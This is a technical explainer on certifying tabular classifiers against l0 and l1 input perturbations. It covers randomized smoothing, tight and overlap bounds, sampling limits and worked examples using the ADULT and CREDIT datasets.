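# Certified robustness of tabular classifiers to l0 and l1 perturbations

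## What does a robustness certificate promise about one row of a table?

A tabular classifier reads one row of a table and assigns it to a class. The row usually mixes categorical fields, such as occupation, with numerical ones, such as age. Fraud detection, credit scoring and medical diagnosis all use these classifiers, and some of the people the rows describe have a reason to alter their data. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that the prediction for one particular row stays the same under every alteration up to a stated size. Most research on altered inputs concerns images, where every feature is a pixel on the same scale, but the fields in a table usually differ in type and scale, so the size of an alteration has to be defined first.

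Hugging Face's *uci adult income* is a copy of a census table that researchers call ADULT. Its first row describes a 39-year-old man with a bachelor's degree who has never married, does clerical work for a state government for 40 hours a week, and had a capital gain of 2,174 dollars. The model has to predict whether he earned more than 50,000 dollars a year, which he did not. Changing only his occupation, from "Adm-clerical" to "Exec-managerial", is one l0 change. Raising his hours from 40 to 52 instead is an l1 shift of 12 hours in raw units.

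### Two budgets

The l0 budget, written r0, is the largest number of features the adversary may change, each to any value. The l1 budget, r1, is the largest sum of absolute changes the adversary may make to the numerical features, after they are put on a common scale.

Counting changed fields suits categories because categories have no natural distance between them. Nothing in the census makes a clerk closer to a salesman than to a manager, and a count only checks whether each field has changed. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, favour the count for tables in general, since it also works when numerical features have different scales. But a count ignores how far a number has moved. Raising the clerk's hours from 40 to 99 uses one unit of r0, the same as raising them from 40 to 41.

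An l1 budget, which limits the total shift across a row, suits an attacker who pays a fixed price for each unit moved, because the total shift is then proportional to the attack's cost. In *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) assign a price to every possible change and express the total for a row as a weighted l1 distance, with the prices as weights. An unweighted l1 budget is the special case where one unit costs the same in every feature, so choosing the units also sets the prices.

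This literature also often uses the l2 and l∞ distances. The l2 distance is the square root of the sum of squared shifts, so one large shift counts for more than several small ones with the same total. The l∞ distance is the largest single shift, so an l∞ budget lets the adversary move every feature by the full amount at once. Kireev and colleagues consider equal budgets for every feature unrealistic in tables.

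### Encoding

Most models cannot read the word "Sales", so programmers turn categories into numbers. The usual method is a one-hot code, which has one column for each possible value, with a 1 in the column of the actual value and 0 everywhere else. A field with four possible values that holds the second one becomes (0, 1, 0, 0). Changing it to the third value gives (0, 0, 1, 0), and two columns have flipped. The same single change is therefore

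- 1 in l0, counted by field (2 if counted by column),
- 2 in l1,
- √2, or about 1.41, in l2.

Changing a category flips two one-hot columns, so an l1 radius below 2, an l2 radius below 1.41, or an l0 budget of 1 counted by column does not cover even one change. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, avoid this problem by counting modified fields, although they train on one-hot columns. Kireev and colleagues avoid it by giving the old value a weight of zero, so that a change counts once, with the weight of the new value.

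*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certifies l2 radii of at most 0.15 on network-traffic data that include flags with the value 0 or 1. Flipping a flag shifts it by 1, so no adversary within the budget can do it. The paper therefore treats the certificate as conservative for these features. But flipping is the only change a flag allows, so the certificate gives no protection against changes to flags.

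### Scaling

An l1 radius has no meaning until its author states how the features were scaled. Two conventions are common. One stretches each feature's observed range to run from 0 to 1. The other subtracts the feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation. OpenML, which hosts another copy of ADULT, lists a range of 1 to 99 and a standard deviation of 12 for weekly hours, and a range of 0 to 99,999 and a standard deviation of 7,385 for capital gain. From those figures:

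| Change to the clerk's row | l1 shift, 0-to-1 scale | l1 shift, standard-deviation scale |
|---|---|---|
| 12 more hours a week | 0.12 | 1.0 |
| 7,385 dollars more capital gain | 0.07 | 1.0 |
| both | 0.20 | 2.0 |

A radius of 1 on the 0-to-1 scale would cover any change to the clerk's hours, but on the standard-deviation scale it covers changes of up to 12 hours. The two single changes add the same l1 distance on one scale, while on the other the extra hours add about 1.7 times as much as the extra gain. On the standard-deviation scale, both changes together have an l1 distance of 2. A one-hot code assigns the same distance to a new occupation, though no fact about work or income makes the two distances equal.

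Both conventions can occur in one paper. In *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) certify models made of decision stumps, which are trees with a single split. They scale DIABETES, a medical table, to the 0-to-1 range and divide ADULT's features by their standard deviations. The two l1 radii therefore can't be compared directly: 0.05 on DIABETES is a twentieth of one feature's range, while 1.5 on ADULT is 18 working hours.

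### The ADULT and CREDIT datasets

Horváth and colleagues used ADULT and a loan table, CREDIT, to test certificates that cover categorical and numerical features together. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), which Barry Becker extracted from the 1994 census database, has 48,842 rows and 14 features. Eight features are categorical, with between 2 and 42 values each, and one-hot encoding turns them into 102 columns. The other six are numerical: age, a census weight, years of education, capital gain, capital loss and weekly hours. Education appears as both a category and a number, so an l0 budget of 1 allows changes that make the two disagree.

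CREDIT is the repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), with 1,000 loan records labelled good or bad risk. It has 20 features, 13 categorical and 7 numerical. Horváth and colleagues give 7 categorical features at one point in their main text, but their appendix and the original documentation, hosted by WU Vienna, both give 13. The documentation also describes a second, all-numeric file of the same loans with 24 columns, in which the editors coded some ordered categories as integers and added indicator columns. The same change to a loan record can therefore alter a different number of columns in each file.

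CREDIT's numerical features are a weaker basis for an l1 certificate than they look. *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version in the same repository, reports severe coding errors in the original. It also lists the loan amount as the result of an unknown monotonic transformation, so no one can convert an l1 shift in that field into Deutschmarks. Only duration, amount and age are properly quantitative. The instalment rate, years at the present address, number of credits and number of dependants are recorded in a few bands. According to SCI2S's *German Credit data set*, the number of credits runs from 1 to 4 and age from 19 to 75. On a 0-to-1 scale, one step in the number of credits is therefore a shift of 0.33, and one year of age is a shift of 0.018. A radius of 0.05 would cover two years of age but not one step in the number of credits, a milder form of the problem with flags.

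CREDIT is also a small dataset. Horváth and colleagues repeated their l1 experiment on five splits of the data. Accuracy averaged over the two classes was 76.9% on ADULT, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and 65.1% on CREDIT, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, so differences of two or three points between methods on CREDIT deserve little weight.

### Certificate and certified radius

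Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, define a certificate as a yes-or-no function of a row x and a budget r. If the answer is yes, then

f(x′) = f(x) for every row x′ within distance r of x,

where f is the classifier. A method with this property is sound. It need not be complete, meaning that it may answer no for a row that is in fact robust. Soundness is what makes the answer a proof; completeness usually costs too much. For ensembles of decision trees a complete method exists, but Horváth and colleagues describe it as intractable in most settings, and faster methods give up completeness by overestimating what the adversary can achieve.

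The certified radius of a row is the largest budget for which the row has a certificate. It is a lower bound on the true robust radius, the largest budget under which the prediction holds. Suppose the nearest row with a different prediction differs from the clerk's in three fields. The clerk's row then has a true l0 radius of 2, and a sound method may return 0, 1 or 2, but nothing larger.

Many certificates also have a small chance of error, which deterministic certificates do not. These certificates come from smoothing, which replaces the model's single answer with a vote over noisy copies of the row, and researchers usually estimate that vote by sampling. Hammoudeh and Lowd include this chance of error in their definition of l0 robustness, where the prediction holds with probability at least 1 − α. Horváth and colleagues give 0.001 as a typical α.

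### Certified accuracy

To judge a model, researchers collect the radii of all the rows in a test set. Certified accuracy at r is the share of test rows that the model classifies correctly and that have a certified radius of at least r. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for one family of neural networks, computes it from the certified radius R, the true label y and the predicted label ŷ of each of N samples. With the report of a radius of exactly r counted as a success, the formula is

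CA(r) = (number of rows with ŷ = y and R ≥ r) / N.

On DIABETES, Horváth and colleagues' best model classifies 77.9% of the test rows correctly, and its certified accuracy at an l1 radius of 0.05 is 72.1%. It classifies another 5.8% of the rows correctly, but without a proof that they are robust at that radius. Some of these rows may be vulnerable, and some may be robust rows that the method failed to certify.

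The requirement that the label be correct matters because a wrong prediction can also be stable. Zargarbashi and colleagues report both certified accuracy and the certified ratio, which is the share of inputs with a certificate whether or not the prediction is right. For an image classifier at an l2 radius of 0.14, the certified ratio was 70.1% and the certified accuracy was 56.1%, so a fifth of the certified predictions were wrong.

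A useless model can also have high certified accuracy. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a classifier that always returns the same class is certified on every input. On ADULT, where 24.6% of the training rows belong to the smaller class, a model that always answers "50,000 or less" would reach a certified accuracy of about 75% at every budget. Horváth and colleagues therefore use balanced certified accuracy, the mean of the certified accuracies within each class, on which the constant model scores 50%.

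Average certified radius is the mean of the certified radii over the test set, counting each misclassified row as zero. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against r, so it can hide the curve's shape. In one experiment on BREASTCANCER, another medical table, Horváth and colleagues compared ways of training under an l2 budget. Training on noisy rows gave an average radius of 0.567, against 0.356 for training on clean rows. At a radius of 0.75, however, certified accuracy was 8.8% for the model trained on noisy rows and 25.5% for the one trained on clean rows. The latter classified only 26.3% of rows correctly, but nearly all of those were still certified at that radius.

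### Why a failed attack is weaker evidence

Attacking a model is a way to test it that takes less computation than certifying it. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) tested a classifier built from boosted decision trees by applying a set of perturbation methods to 1,000 test rows of network traffic. For one method, the testers had to specify which categorical fields could change together and how far each number could move. If a row survives these attacks, a different method or different settings may still succeed on it. But a successful attack proves that no sound certificate can exist for that row at that budget. Successful attacks therefore give an upper bound on the true robust radius, while certificates give a lower bound.

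An attack that tries every allowed change is also a certification method. The clerk's eight categorical fields have 9, 16, 7, 15, 6, 5, 2 and 42 possible values, so exactly 94 other rows differ from his in one of them. Running a deterministic model on all 94 gives a complete certificate for r0 = 1 over the categorical fields. There are 3,390 rows to try for r0 = 2 and 61,672 for r0 = 3. Simple enumeration doesn't work for numerical features, which can take any value.

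### The row received and the row before alteration

Researchers compute certified accuracy on unaltered test rows with known labels. The operator of a working system can certify only the row they receive, which has no known label and which someone may already have altered.

If the received row has a certificate at r and the attacker stayed within r, the unaltered row lies inside the certified region and would have received the same prediction. Both conditions are necessary. An attacker who can make four changes can push a row so far into the wrong class that the altered version earns a certificate at r0 = 1. Cullen and colleagues therefore describe a certificate as a bound on the distance to the nearest change of class, which does not show whether the received row is clean or its prediction correct.

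The argument also relies on distance being symmetric, so that the original is as far from the altered row as the altered row is from the original. This holds for l0 and l1 but not for the price lists of Kireev and colleagues, where a change and its reversal may cost different amounts. Suppose that moving from value A to value B costs 1, moving back costs 10, and the attacker has 5 to spend. An operator who receives B and checks only the values reachable from B for 5 will miss A. Zargarbashi and colleagues handle such cases with an inverse ball, the set of all rows from which an attacker could have reached the received one.

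Even with a symmetric distance, a certificate at radius r for the original row does not guarantee one for the altered row that the classifier receives. If the alteration is within r, the prediction stays the same, but rows within r of the altered row can be up to 2r from the original, where the prediction may change. Without a certificate for the altered row, the operator may have to discard a prediction that the attacker did not change.

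## How does voting over noisy copies produce a guarantee?

Randomized smoothing, the vote over noisy copies of a row, certifies a prediction without trying every row the adversary could submit. Similar rows produce similar collections of noisy copies, so a small change to the row can shift the vote only by a limited amount. If the winning class leads by more than that amount, the change cannot alter the prediction.

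### The smoothed classifier

1. A noise rule φ turns a row x into a random noisy row φ(x). It might replace some categories or add random amounts to the numbers.
2. An ordinary model f, called the base classifier, labels the noisy row.
3. The vote share of a class y is the probability, over the noise, that f returns y: Pr[f(φ(x)) = y].
4. The smoothed classifier g returns the class with the largest vote share, p.

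Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, named the method and proved their guarantee for any function f, even a random one. The proof therefore covers neural networks, boosted trees and models that the operator can only query. But the guarantee applies to g, the vote over noisy copies, so an operator who wants the protection has to deploy g rather than f alone.

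The vote is only useful if f does well on noisy rows, so Cohen and colleagues add noise to the training data too. More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, their smoothed classifier was 67% accurate with a noise standard deviation of 0.25 and 44% accurate with a standard deviation of 1.

### The overlap bound

Let P and Q be the distributions of noisy copies of the original row x and an altered row x′, respectively. Their total variation distance, Δ, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one set of outcomes. It is 0 when the distributions are the same and 1 when they have no outcome in common.

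The proof takes a few lines. Let S be the set of noisy rows that f assigns to the winning class. The vote share of that class is P(S) at the original row and Q(S) at the altered one. By the definition of Δ, these two numbers differ by at most Δ, so

vote share at x′ ≥ p − Δ.

If p > 0.5 + Δ, the class still has more than half the votes at x′, and g returns it there too.

For example, CREDIT's housing field has the values "rent", "own" and "free". Suppose the noise keeps the recorded value with probability 0.6 and switches to each of the other two with probability 0.2. If an applicant who rents claims to own a home, "rent" appears in 60% of noisy copies of the original row and 20% of noisy copies of the altered row. No set of outcomes has a larger difference in probability between the two rows, so Δ = 0.4 and the bound requires a vote share above 0.9. Noise in the other fields doesn't affect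 Δ as long as it is independent of the housing noise, because those fields are the same in both rows.

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of the bound that also uses the runner-up's vote share. The prediction holds if the winner's share exceeds the runner-up's by more than 2Δ. This is the same condition as before when there are two classes, but with more classes it can certify a winner with less than half the votes. For example, a lead of 45% to 10% is enough for any Δ below 0.175.

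Blum and colleagues also prove a converse for noise added to the input. If such noise certifies robustness to a change for every base classifier whose lead exceeds δ, then the noise distributions around the original and changed inputs differ by at most δ in total variation. A certificate that works for every model with a narrow lead therefore needs noise that makes the two inputs hard to tell apart.

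### The tight bound

The overlap bound subtracts the same Δ whatever the vote share, which is often too much. In the housing example, a class loses the full 0.4 only if it gets every vote from copies with "rent" and none from copies with "own", so its vote share at the original row is at most 0.8. A class with a share of 0.85 must get some votes from copies with "own". These copies are three times as common after the alteration, so the class loses less than 0.4.

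Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, make this argument exact. They look for the lowest vote share at x′ among all classifiers whose vote share at x is p:

1. For every outcome z, compute the likelihood ratio P(z)/Q(z), and group outcomes with the same ratio into regions. Sort the regions from the highest ratio η₁ to the lowest.
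2. In each region, consider only the fraction of outcomes that vote for the class. P and Q are proportional to each other there, so it makes no difference which outcomes these are.
3. Give the votes in the first region to the class, then those in the second, and so on until their total probability under P reaches p. The last region, number H, may be only partly filled.
4. Add up the probability of the filled part under Q. This is the worst possible vote share at x′.

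As a formula, with L₁, L₂ and so on for the regions,

worst share = Q(L₁) + … + Q(L_{H−1}) + (p − P(L₁) − … − P(L_{H−1})) / η_H.

For the housing example with p = 0.85, the calculation is:

| Noisy value | Probability from "rent" | Probability from "own" | Ratio | Part filled | Votes at the altered row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rent | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | all | 0.20 |
| free | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | all | 0.20 |
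| own | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1/3 | a quarter | 0.15 |

The tight bound gives a worst share of 0.55, so the class keeps its majority and the row is certified against this change. The overlap bound gives 0.45, which is too low to certify the row. Setting the worst share to 0.5 and solving for p shows that the tight bound requires p above 0.833, while the overlap bound requires p above 0.9.

The greedy order gives the worst classifier because, under any other order, a swap can lower the share at x′. Suppose a classifier leaves some votes unused in a region with a high ratio η_high while using votes in a region with a lower ratio η_low. Moving a small amount of probability ε from the lower-ratio region to the higher-ratio one leaves the share at x at p. At x′ it removes ε/η_low votes and adds only ε/η_high, so the share there falls.

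This argument is the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which identifies the best test for deciding which of two distributions produced an observation. Here the two distributions are those of the noisy copies of x and of x′, and the worst-case classifier votes for the class only on the copies that are most probable under x relative to x′.

Certifying a whole budget requires the worst share to stay above one half for every x′ within the budget. Calculating the worst share involves the noise and the two rows but not the model. When the noise makes the worst share the same for all changes of the same size, one calculation per budget gives the smallest sufficient vote share, and certifying a row only requires comparing its p with that number.

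For some noise distributions, the finer analysis doesn't improve on the overlap bound. Uniform noise has the same density everywhere it can reach, so each outcome is either possible from only one row or equally likely from both. The first region contains the outcomes possible only under P, and has probability Δ under P and zero under Q. Every later vote counts equally at both rows, so the worst share is p − Δ, which is the same as the overlap bound.

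With Gaussian noise, the ratio varies continuously, and the regions become thin slices perpendicular to the direction of the change. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst-case classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction. Their bound gives an l2 radius of σΦ⁻¹(p), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

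### What "tight" means

The bound of Lee and colleagues is tight over all classifiers with the given vote share p. For two classes, no method using only p can certify a larger radius, because some classifier with that vote share changes its prediction just beyond the certified radius. The model in use may still be robust at a larger radius.

Suppose "good risk" wins the vote in the housing example. The worst-case classifier labels every noisy copy whose housing value is "rent" or "free" as a good risk, and three quarters of the copies with "own" as bad risks. A lender's model is unlikely to treat home owners that way, but the vote share alone cannot rule it out.

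*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) distinguishes a noise-based certificate from a perfect certificate. A noise-based certificate holds for every classifier that responds to the noise in the same way as the model. A perfect certificate is the best possible one for the smoothed version of that particular model, and the difference between the two is the underestimation. The paper's method can also use the model's responses to several noises instead of one. Each extra measurement rules out some of the other classifiers that the certificate must cover, so the bound can only improve.

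For some models, the certified radius is exact. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing a two-class linear classifier with Gaussian noise leaves its predictions unchanged, and that the certified l2 radius equals the input's distance from the decision boundary.

### Estimating the vote share

Both proofs assume that p is known. Computing it exactly means adding up the probabilities of all the noisy rows that the model assigns to the class, which is feasible only when the noise has few outcomes or the model has a simple structure. Otherwise researchers estimate p by sampling.

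The procedure of Cohen and colleagues first draws 100 noisy copies and takes the most common class as its guess. It then draws 100,000 new copies, counts the votes k for that class, and computes a lower bound on p from k. If the bound is above one half, the procedure returns the class and its radius; otherwise it abstains. The second batch has to be new because the class may have won the first batch partly by luck, so its count there would tend to overstate its share.

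The usual lower bound on p is the Clopper-Pearson bound, the smallest value of p for which the probability of k or more votes out of n is at least α, the chosen error rate. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) writes it as the α-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, which most statistical software can compute. The worst share at x′ never falls when p rises, so replacing p with a lower bound keeps the certificate valid.

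With α = 0.001, the procedure has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of returning a false radius for any given row. That chance comes from the random sampling and doesn't depend on the adversary's skill. If an analyst certified all 48,842 rows of ADULT this way, the expected number of false certificates would be at most 49.

The number of votes a row needs depends on how far its vote share is from the threshold. In the housing example, the threshold is 0.833, and 38 unanimous votes are enough to bring the lower bound on the vote share above it. If the winner gets 85% of the votes, this takes nearly 5,000 votes.

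Predicting a class without certifying a radius takes fewer samples. Cohen and colleagues' classifier compares the vote counts of the two leading classes and abstains if the difference could be due to chance. On ImageNet it abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. They also point out that an attacker who stays inside the certified radius cannot change the winner of the exact vote but may reduce the winner's share to just above one half, where the classifier, which only samples the vote, will often abstain. Causing abstentions may be enough for an attacker who wants to delay a fraud check.

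### The sampling cap

Even a unanimous vote does not prove that p is 1. If all n votes agree, the Clopper-Pearson bound is the value of p for which n agreeing votes have probability α, which means pⁿ = α and p = α^(1/n). For 100,000 votes and an error rate of 0.001,

0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993.

No row can get a higher bound from that many samples, however stable its prediction is. This cap affects some noise distributions much more than others. The table gives the largest radius that n unanimous votes can certify. The radius is in units of σ for Gaussian noise and in units of the half-width λ for uniform noise, where the l1 radius is λ(2p − 1).

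| Unanimous votes | Lower bound on p | Largest l2 radius, Gaussian | Largest l1 radius, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.00σ | 0.00λ |
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.87λ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 0.99λ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 1.00λ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ | 1.00λ |

The Gaussian radius has no upper limit as p approaches 1, so each tenfold increase in samples still adds to it. Curves of certified accuracy for Gaussian noise therefore fall suddenly to zero at the cap, as Cohen and colleagues observed. The uniform-noise radius cannot exceed λ, and 1,000 votes are enough to certify a radius close to that limit. For l0 perturbations, the cap rules out any budget that requires a vote share above 0.99993.

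*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) shows that the Clopper-Pearson bound is more cautious than necessary. A count of n votes has only n + 1 possible results, so the bound cannot have an error rate of exactly α for every p. When p is above the bound's largest possible value, the bound never errs, even though an error rate of α is allowed. Voráček's version adds a random draw that interpolates between neighbouring counts. Its error rate is exactly α for every p, and no valid interval is less conservative. The improvement is greatest near p = 1.

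### The cost of sampling

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) identifies computation as one of smoothing's two drawbacks, along with a guarantee that is only probabilistic and needs more samples for greater confidence. Computation is less of a problem for tables, where models are usually much smaller than image networks, but a system that screens every payment may still be unable to run its model thousands of times per row.

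Many researchers draw fewer samples. *RRISE* (2026), for instance, tests standard smoothing with 500 to 10,000 samples per image. Voráček instead lets the number depend on the input. With a fixed sample size, an analyst may see after ten votes that a row has no chance of being certified and still have to draw the rest. Or 100,000 votes may be too few, and the analyst cannot draw more and test again, because the first test has used up the permitted error. A confidence sequence solves both problems by giving bounds that hold at every sample size at once. One construction recomputes the bound only when the number of samples reaches a power of two, 2ᵏ, and allows an error of α/(k(k + 1)) each time. These errors add up to no more than α, so the analyst can stop as soon as the answer is clear.

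Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the certificate with a faster test, which they call a proxy certificate. The test adds noise to the input once, runs the model once and approves the prediction if the model's score for it exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they run the full smoothing certificate on a few hundred unlabelled inputs and measure how often the proxy approves an input that the full certificate rejects. They choose the lowest threshold that keeps this rate within a limit.

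The limit on the approval rate has to allow for an attacker who alters an input to get it approved. Approval is a yes-or-no answer to a noisy input, so the same argument that bounds a vote share also bounds the approval rate. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5, the rate on unaltered inputs must stay below about 2.7% to guarantee that it stays within a 5% tolerance on inputs altered by up to 0.14 in l2 distance.

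Their main results are for ImageNet images and l2 changes, with a ResNet-50 network and a tolerance of 5%:

| l2 radius | Certified accuracy, full smoothing | Certified accuracy, proxy | Measured false approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 56.1% | 48.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 53.6% | 41.7% | 1.3% |
| 0.50 | 47.6% | 28.0% | 0.3% |

Deciding whether to approve an input takes one forward pass (one run of the model), compared with 1,950 for full smoothing. The label still comes from a vote over 50 noisy copies, so the total is 51 passes instead of 2,000, about 39 times fewer. In a second mode, the system runs the full certificate whenever the proxy does not approve an input. At a radius of 0.14, this mode certified 72.4% of the images, whether or not the predicted label was correct, compared with 70.1% for smoothing alone. It needed 829 passes on average. It can certify slightly more images than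 smoothing alone because the proxy may approve inputs that the full certificate would reject.

The proxy quickly becomes less useful as the radius grows. At a radius of 0.75, the limit on the false approval rate for unaltered inputs drops to about 0.08%. As a precaution, the calibration formula adds one to the count of false approvals, which with 500 calibration images already makes the rate 0.2%. No threshold can therefore meet the limit, so the standard version of the method gives no result at that radius.

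A more serious loss for security is that the 5% limit applies to the average over all inputs. An ordinary certificate bounds the chance of error for each row, but a proxy certificate does not, and Zargarbashi and colleagues state that the error can exceed the tolerance within a class or subgroup. If 2% of the rows in a payment table are frauds, the proxy could approve a wrong prediction for every altered fraud and still be well within the 5% limit. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest the method for uses that tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate. They tested it on images and news texts, but not on tables.

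### Using more information about the model

Smoothing treats the model as a black box. A бound on how fast the model's scores can change provides a second source of guarantees. This bound is the model's Lipschitz constant, the largest change in its output per unit of change in its input. Brau and colleagues describe networks designed to have a known constant, so a single forward pass can certify a prediction. The prediction holds within a radius equal to the top score's lead over the runner-up, divided by the constant and by a factor that depends on the distance in use. This certificate requires no sampling and has no chance of error, but the designs restrict the network. On ImageNet at an l2 radius of 0.14, the best certified accuracy that Zargarbashi and colleagues list for such a network is 41.2%, below their smoothing results on a different architecture.

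*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. The worst-case classifier for Gaussian noise switches classes abruptly at its boundary. A model whose scores have a small Lipschitz constant cannot switch that abruptly, so excluding abrupt classifiers from the analysis gives a larger radius. The gain is greatest when the vote share p is low, and it disappears as p approaches 1 or the noise becomes large.

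These larger radii are not yet certificates, because a certificate requires an upper limit on the constant. Delattre and colleagues estimate the constant by searching for the steepest change near an input, which may miss a steeper one. For a standard ResNet-110 trained with noise of σ = 0.5, the search gave 19, while the proven limit, found by multiplying the constants of the layers, was 9.7 billion. For a network designed to have a small constant, the two figures were 4.8 and 6. Delattre and colleagues present their results as an explanation of why smoothed models resist attacks better than their certificates indicate.

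The other improvement by Delattre and colleagues gives a valid certificate. Comparing the winning class with the runner-up, instead of with all other classes together, can give a larger radius, but it requires confidence bounds for many classes at once. Dividing the permitted error among 1,000 classes makes each bound loose. They therefore merge the unlikely classes, which typically leaves three to five groups.

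Both ideas help less on tabular data. ADULT and CREDIT have two classes, so the runner-up's share is always 1 − p and there is nothing to merge. Decision trees, which are common in tabular work, have no finite Lipschitz constant because their scores jump at every split.

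## How is a model certified by randomly replacing categorical values?

Adding a random amount to an occupation has no meaning, so smoothing a categorical field requires noise that swaps one value for another. Lee and colleagues designed such noise, here called substitution noise, and applied their tight bound to it. In a field with K possible values, the noise keeps the recorded value with probability a and otherwise picks one of the other K − 1 values at random. Each of those has probability

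b = (1 − a)/(K − 1).

The noise treats each field independently. The noise in the housing example was of this kind, with K = 3 and a = 0.6.

### One threshold for each budget

Substitution noise treats all values alike, so if every field has the same K and a, relabelling the values or reordering the fields doesn't change its probabilities. A result proved for one pair of rows that differ in r0 fields therefore holds for every such pair. Lee and colleagues use a row of zeros and a row of r0 ones followed by zeros. With r0 = 2, their result also applies to a clerk who changes his occupation and marital status.

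The method groups noisy rows into regions by two counts: u, the number of fields where the noisy row differs from the original row, and v, the number where it differs from the altered row. If a row has d fields, a noisy row in a given region has probability a^(d−u)·b^u if it came from the original and a^(d−v)·b^v if it came from the altered row. The likelihood ratio of original to altered is therefore (a/b)^(v−u), which is the same for every row in the region, so the greedy fill applies directly.

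Running the fill until the altered row has exactly half the votes gives the threshold for the given a, K and r0. This threshold is the vote share that a class must exceed at the original row. A row's certified radius is the largest r0 whose threshold is below the row's p.

The factors for fields that the adversary leaves unchanged cancel from the ratio, so only the r0 changed fields matter. In each of these, the noisy value matches the original row, the altered row or neither. If s is the number of matches with the original row minus the number of matches with the altered row, the ratio is (a/b)^s. Since s is an integer from −r0 to r0, there are 2·r0 + 1 regions, regardless of the number of columns.

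### Five categories, worked by hand

Suppose that every field has five possible values and a = 0.4, so b = 0.15. For one changed field, the regions are:

| Noisy value | s | Probability from the original | Probability from the altered row | Votes at the altered row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original value | 1 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| one of the three others | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| altered value | −1 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0 |

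The votes at the altered row must total 0.5. The top region contributes 0.15, and the remaining 0.35 comes from the middle region, where a vote counts equally at both rows. At the original row, the same votes total 0.40 + 0.35 = 0.75, so certifying the prediction against one change requires p > 0.75.

With two changed fields, s = 1 means that one field matches the original and the other matches neither row. Either field can be the match, so the probability starting from the original is 2 × 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.36.

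| s | Probability from the original | Probability from the altered row | Votes at the altered row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1600 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| 1 | 0.3600 | 0.1350 | 0.1350 |
| 0 | 0.3225 | 0.3225 | 0.3225 |
| −1 | 0.1350 | 0.3600 | 0.0200 |
| −2 | 0.0225 | 0.1600 | 0 |

The top three regions supply 0.48 of the votes at the altered row. The last 0.02 comes from s = −1, where each vote at the altered row corresponds to 3/8 of a vote at the original, so this region adds 0.02 × 3/8 = 0.0075 to the threshold. The threshold is 0.16 + 0.36 + 0.3225 + 0.0075 = 0.85.

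For three changes:

| s | Probability from the original | Probability from the altered row | Votes at the altered row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.064000 | 0.003375 | 0.003375 |
| 2 | 0.216000 | 0.030375 | 0.030375 |
| 1 | 0.315000 | 0.118125 | 0.118125 |
| 0 | 0.253125 | 0.253125 | 0.253125 |
| −1 | 0.118125 | 0.315000 | 0.095000 |
| −2 | 0.030375 | 0.216000 | 0 |
| −3 | 0.003375 | 0.064000 | 0 |

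The top four regions supply 0.405 of the votes at the altered row and 0.848125 at the original. Bringing the altered row's share to 0.5 takes another 0.095, which adds 0.035625 at the original. Certifying three changes therefore requires p > 0.88375.

The same method gives the other thresholds below. With a = 0.8, the noise is much milder and b is 0.05.

| r0 | Tight bound, a = 0.4 | Overlap bound, a = 0.4 | Tight bound, a = 0.8 |
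|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.969 |
| 2 | 0.850 | 0.863 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 0.884 | 0.943 | 0.99988 |
| 4 | 0.913 | none | 0.99997 |

The two bounds are equal for one change because the fill stops in the region where votes count equally. The gap between them grows quickly with more changes, and at four changes the overlap bound would require a vote share above 1.

Milder noise raises every threshold. At a = 0.8, certifying four changes requires a probability above 0.99993, the most that 100,000 unanimous votes can establish, so no row can have a certified radius above 3 with that many samples. At a = 0.4 the thresholds are much lower, but the noise leaves only two fields in five unchanged on average, and the base classifier must predict the class from what remains. At a = 0.2, all five values are equally likely. The threshold is then 0.5 for every budget, but the noisy copies carry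 no information about the row, so the smoothed classifier gives every row the same answer.

### Why the calculation uses whole numbers

Lee and colleagues did not cancel the unchanged fields, so their probabilities include a factor for every coordinate. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 coordinates. With a = 0.2, the probability that the noise keeps all of them has more than 100,000 zeros after the decimal point, while ordinary floating-point numbers can represent only about 320. Using logarithms avoids the underflow but makes the rounding errors hard to bound, and rounding a threshold down even slightly could lead to certifying a row that is not robust.

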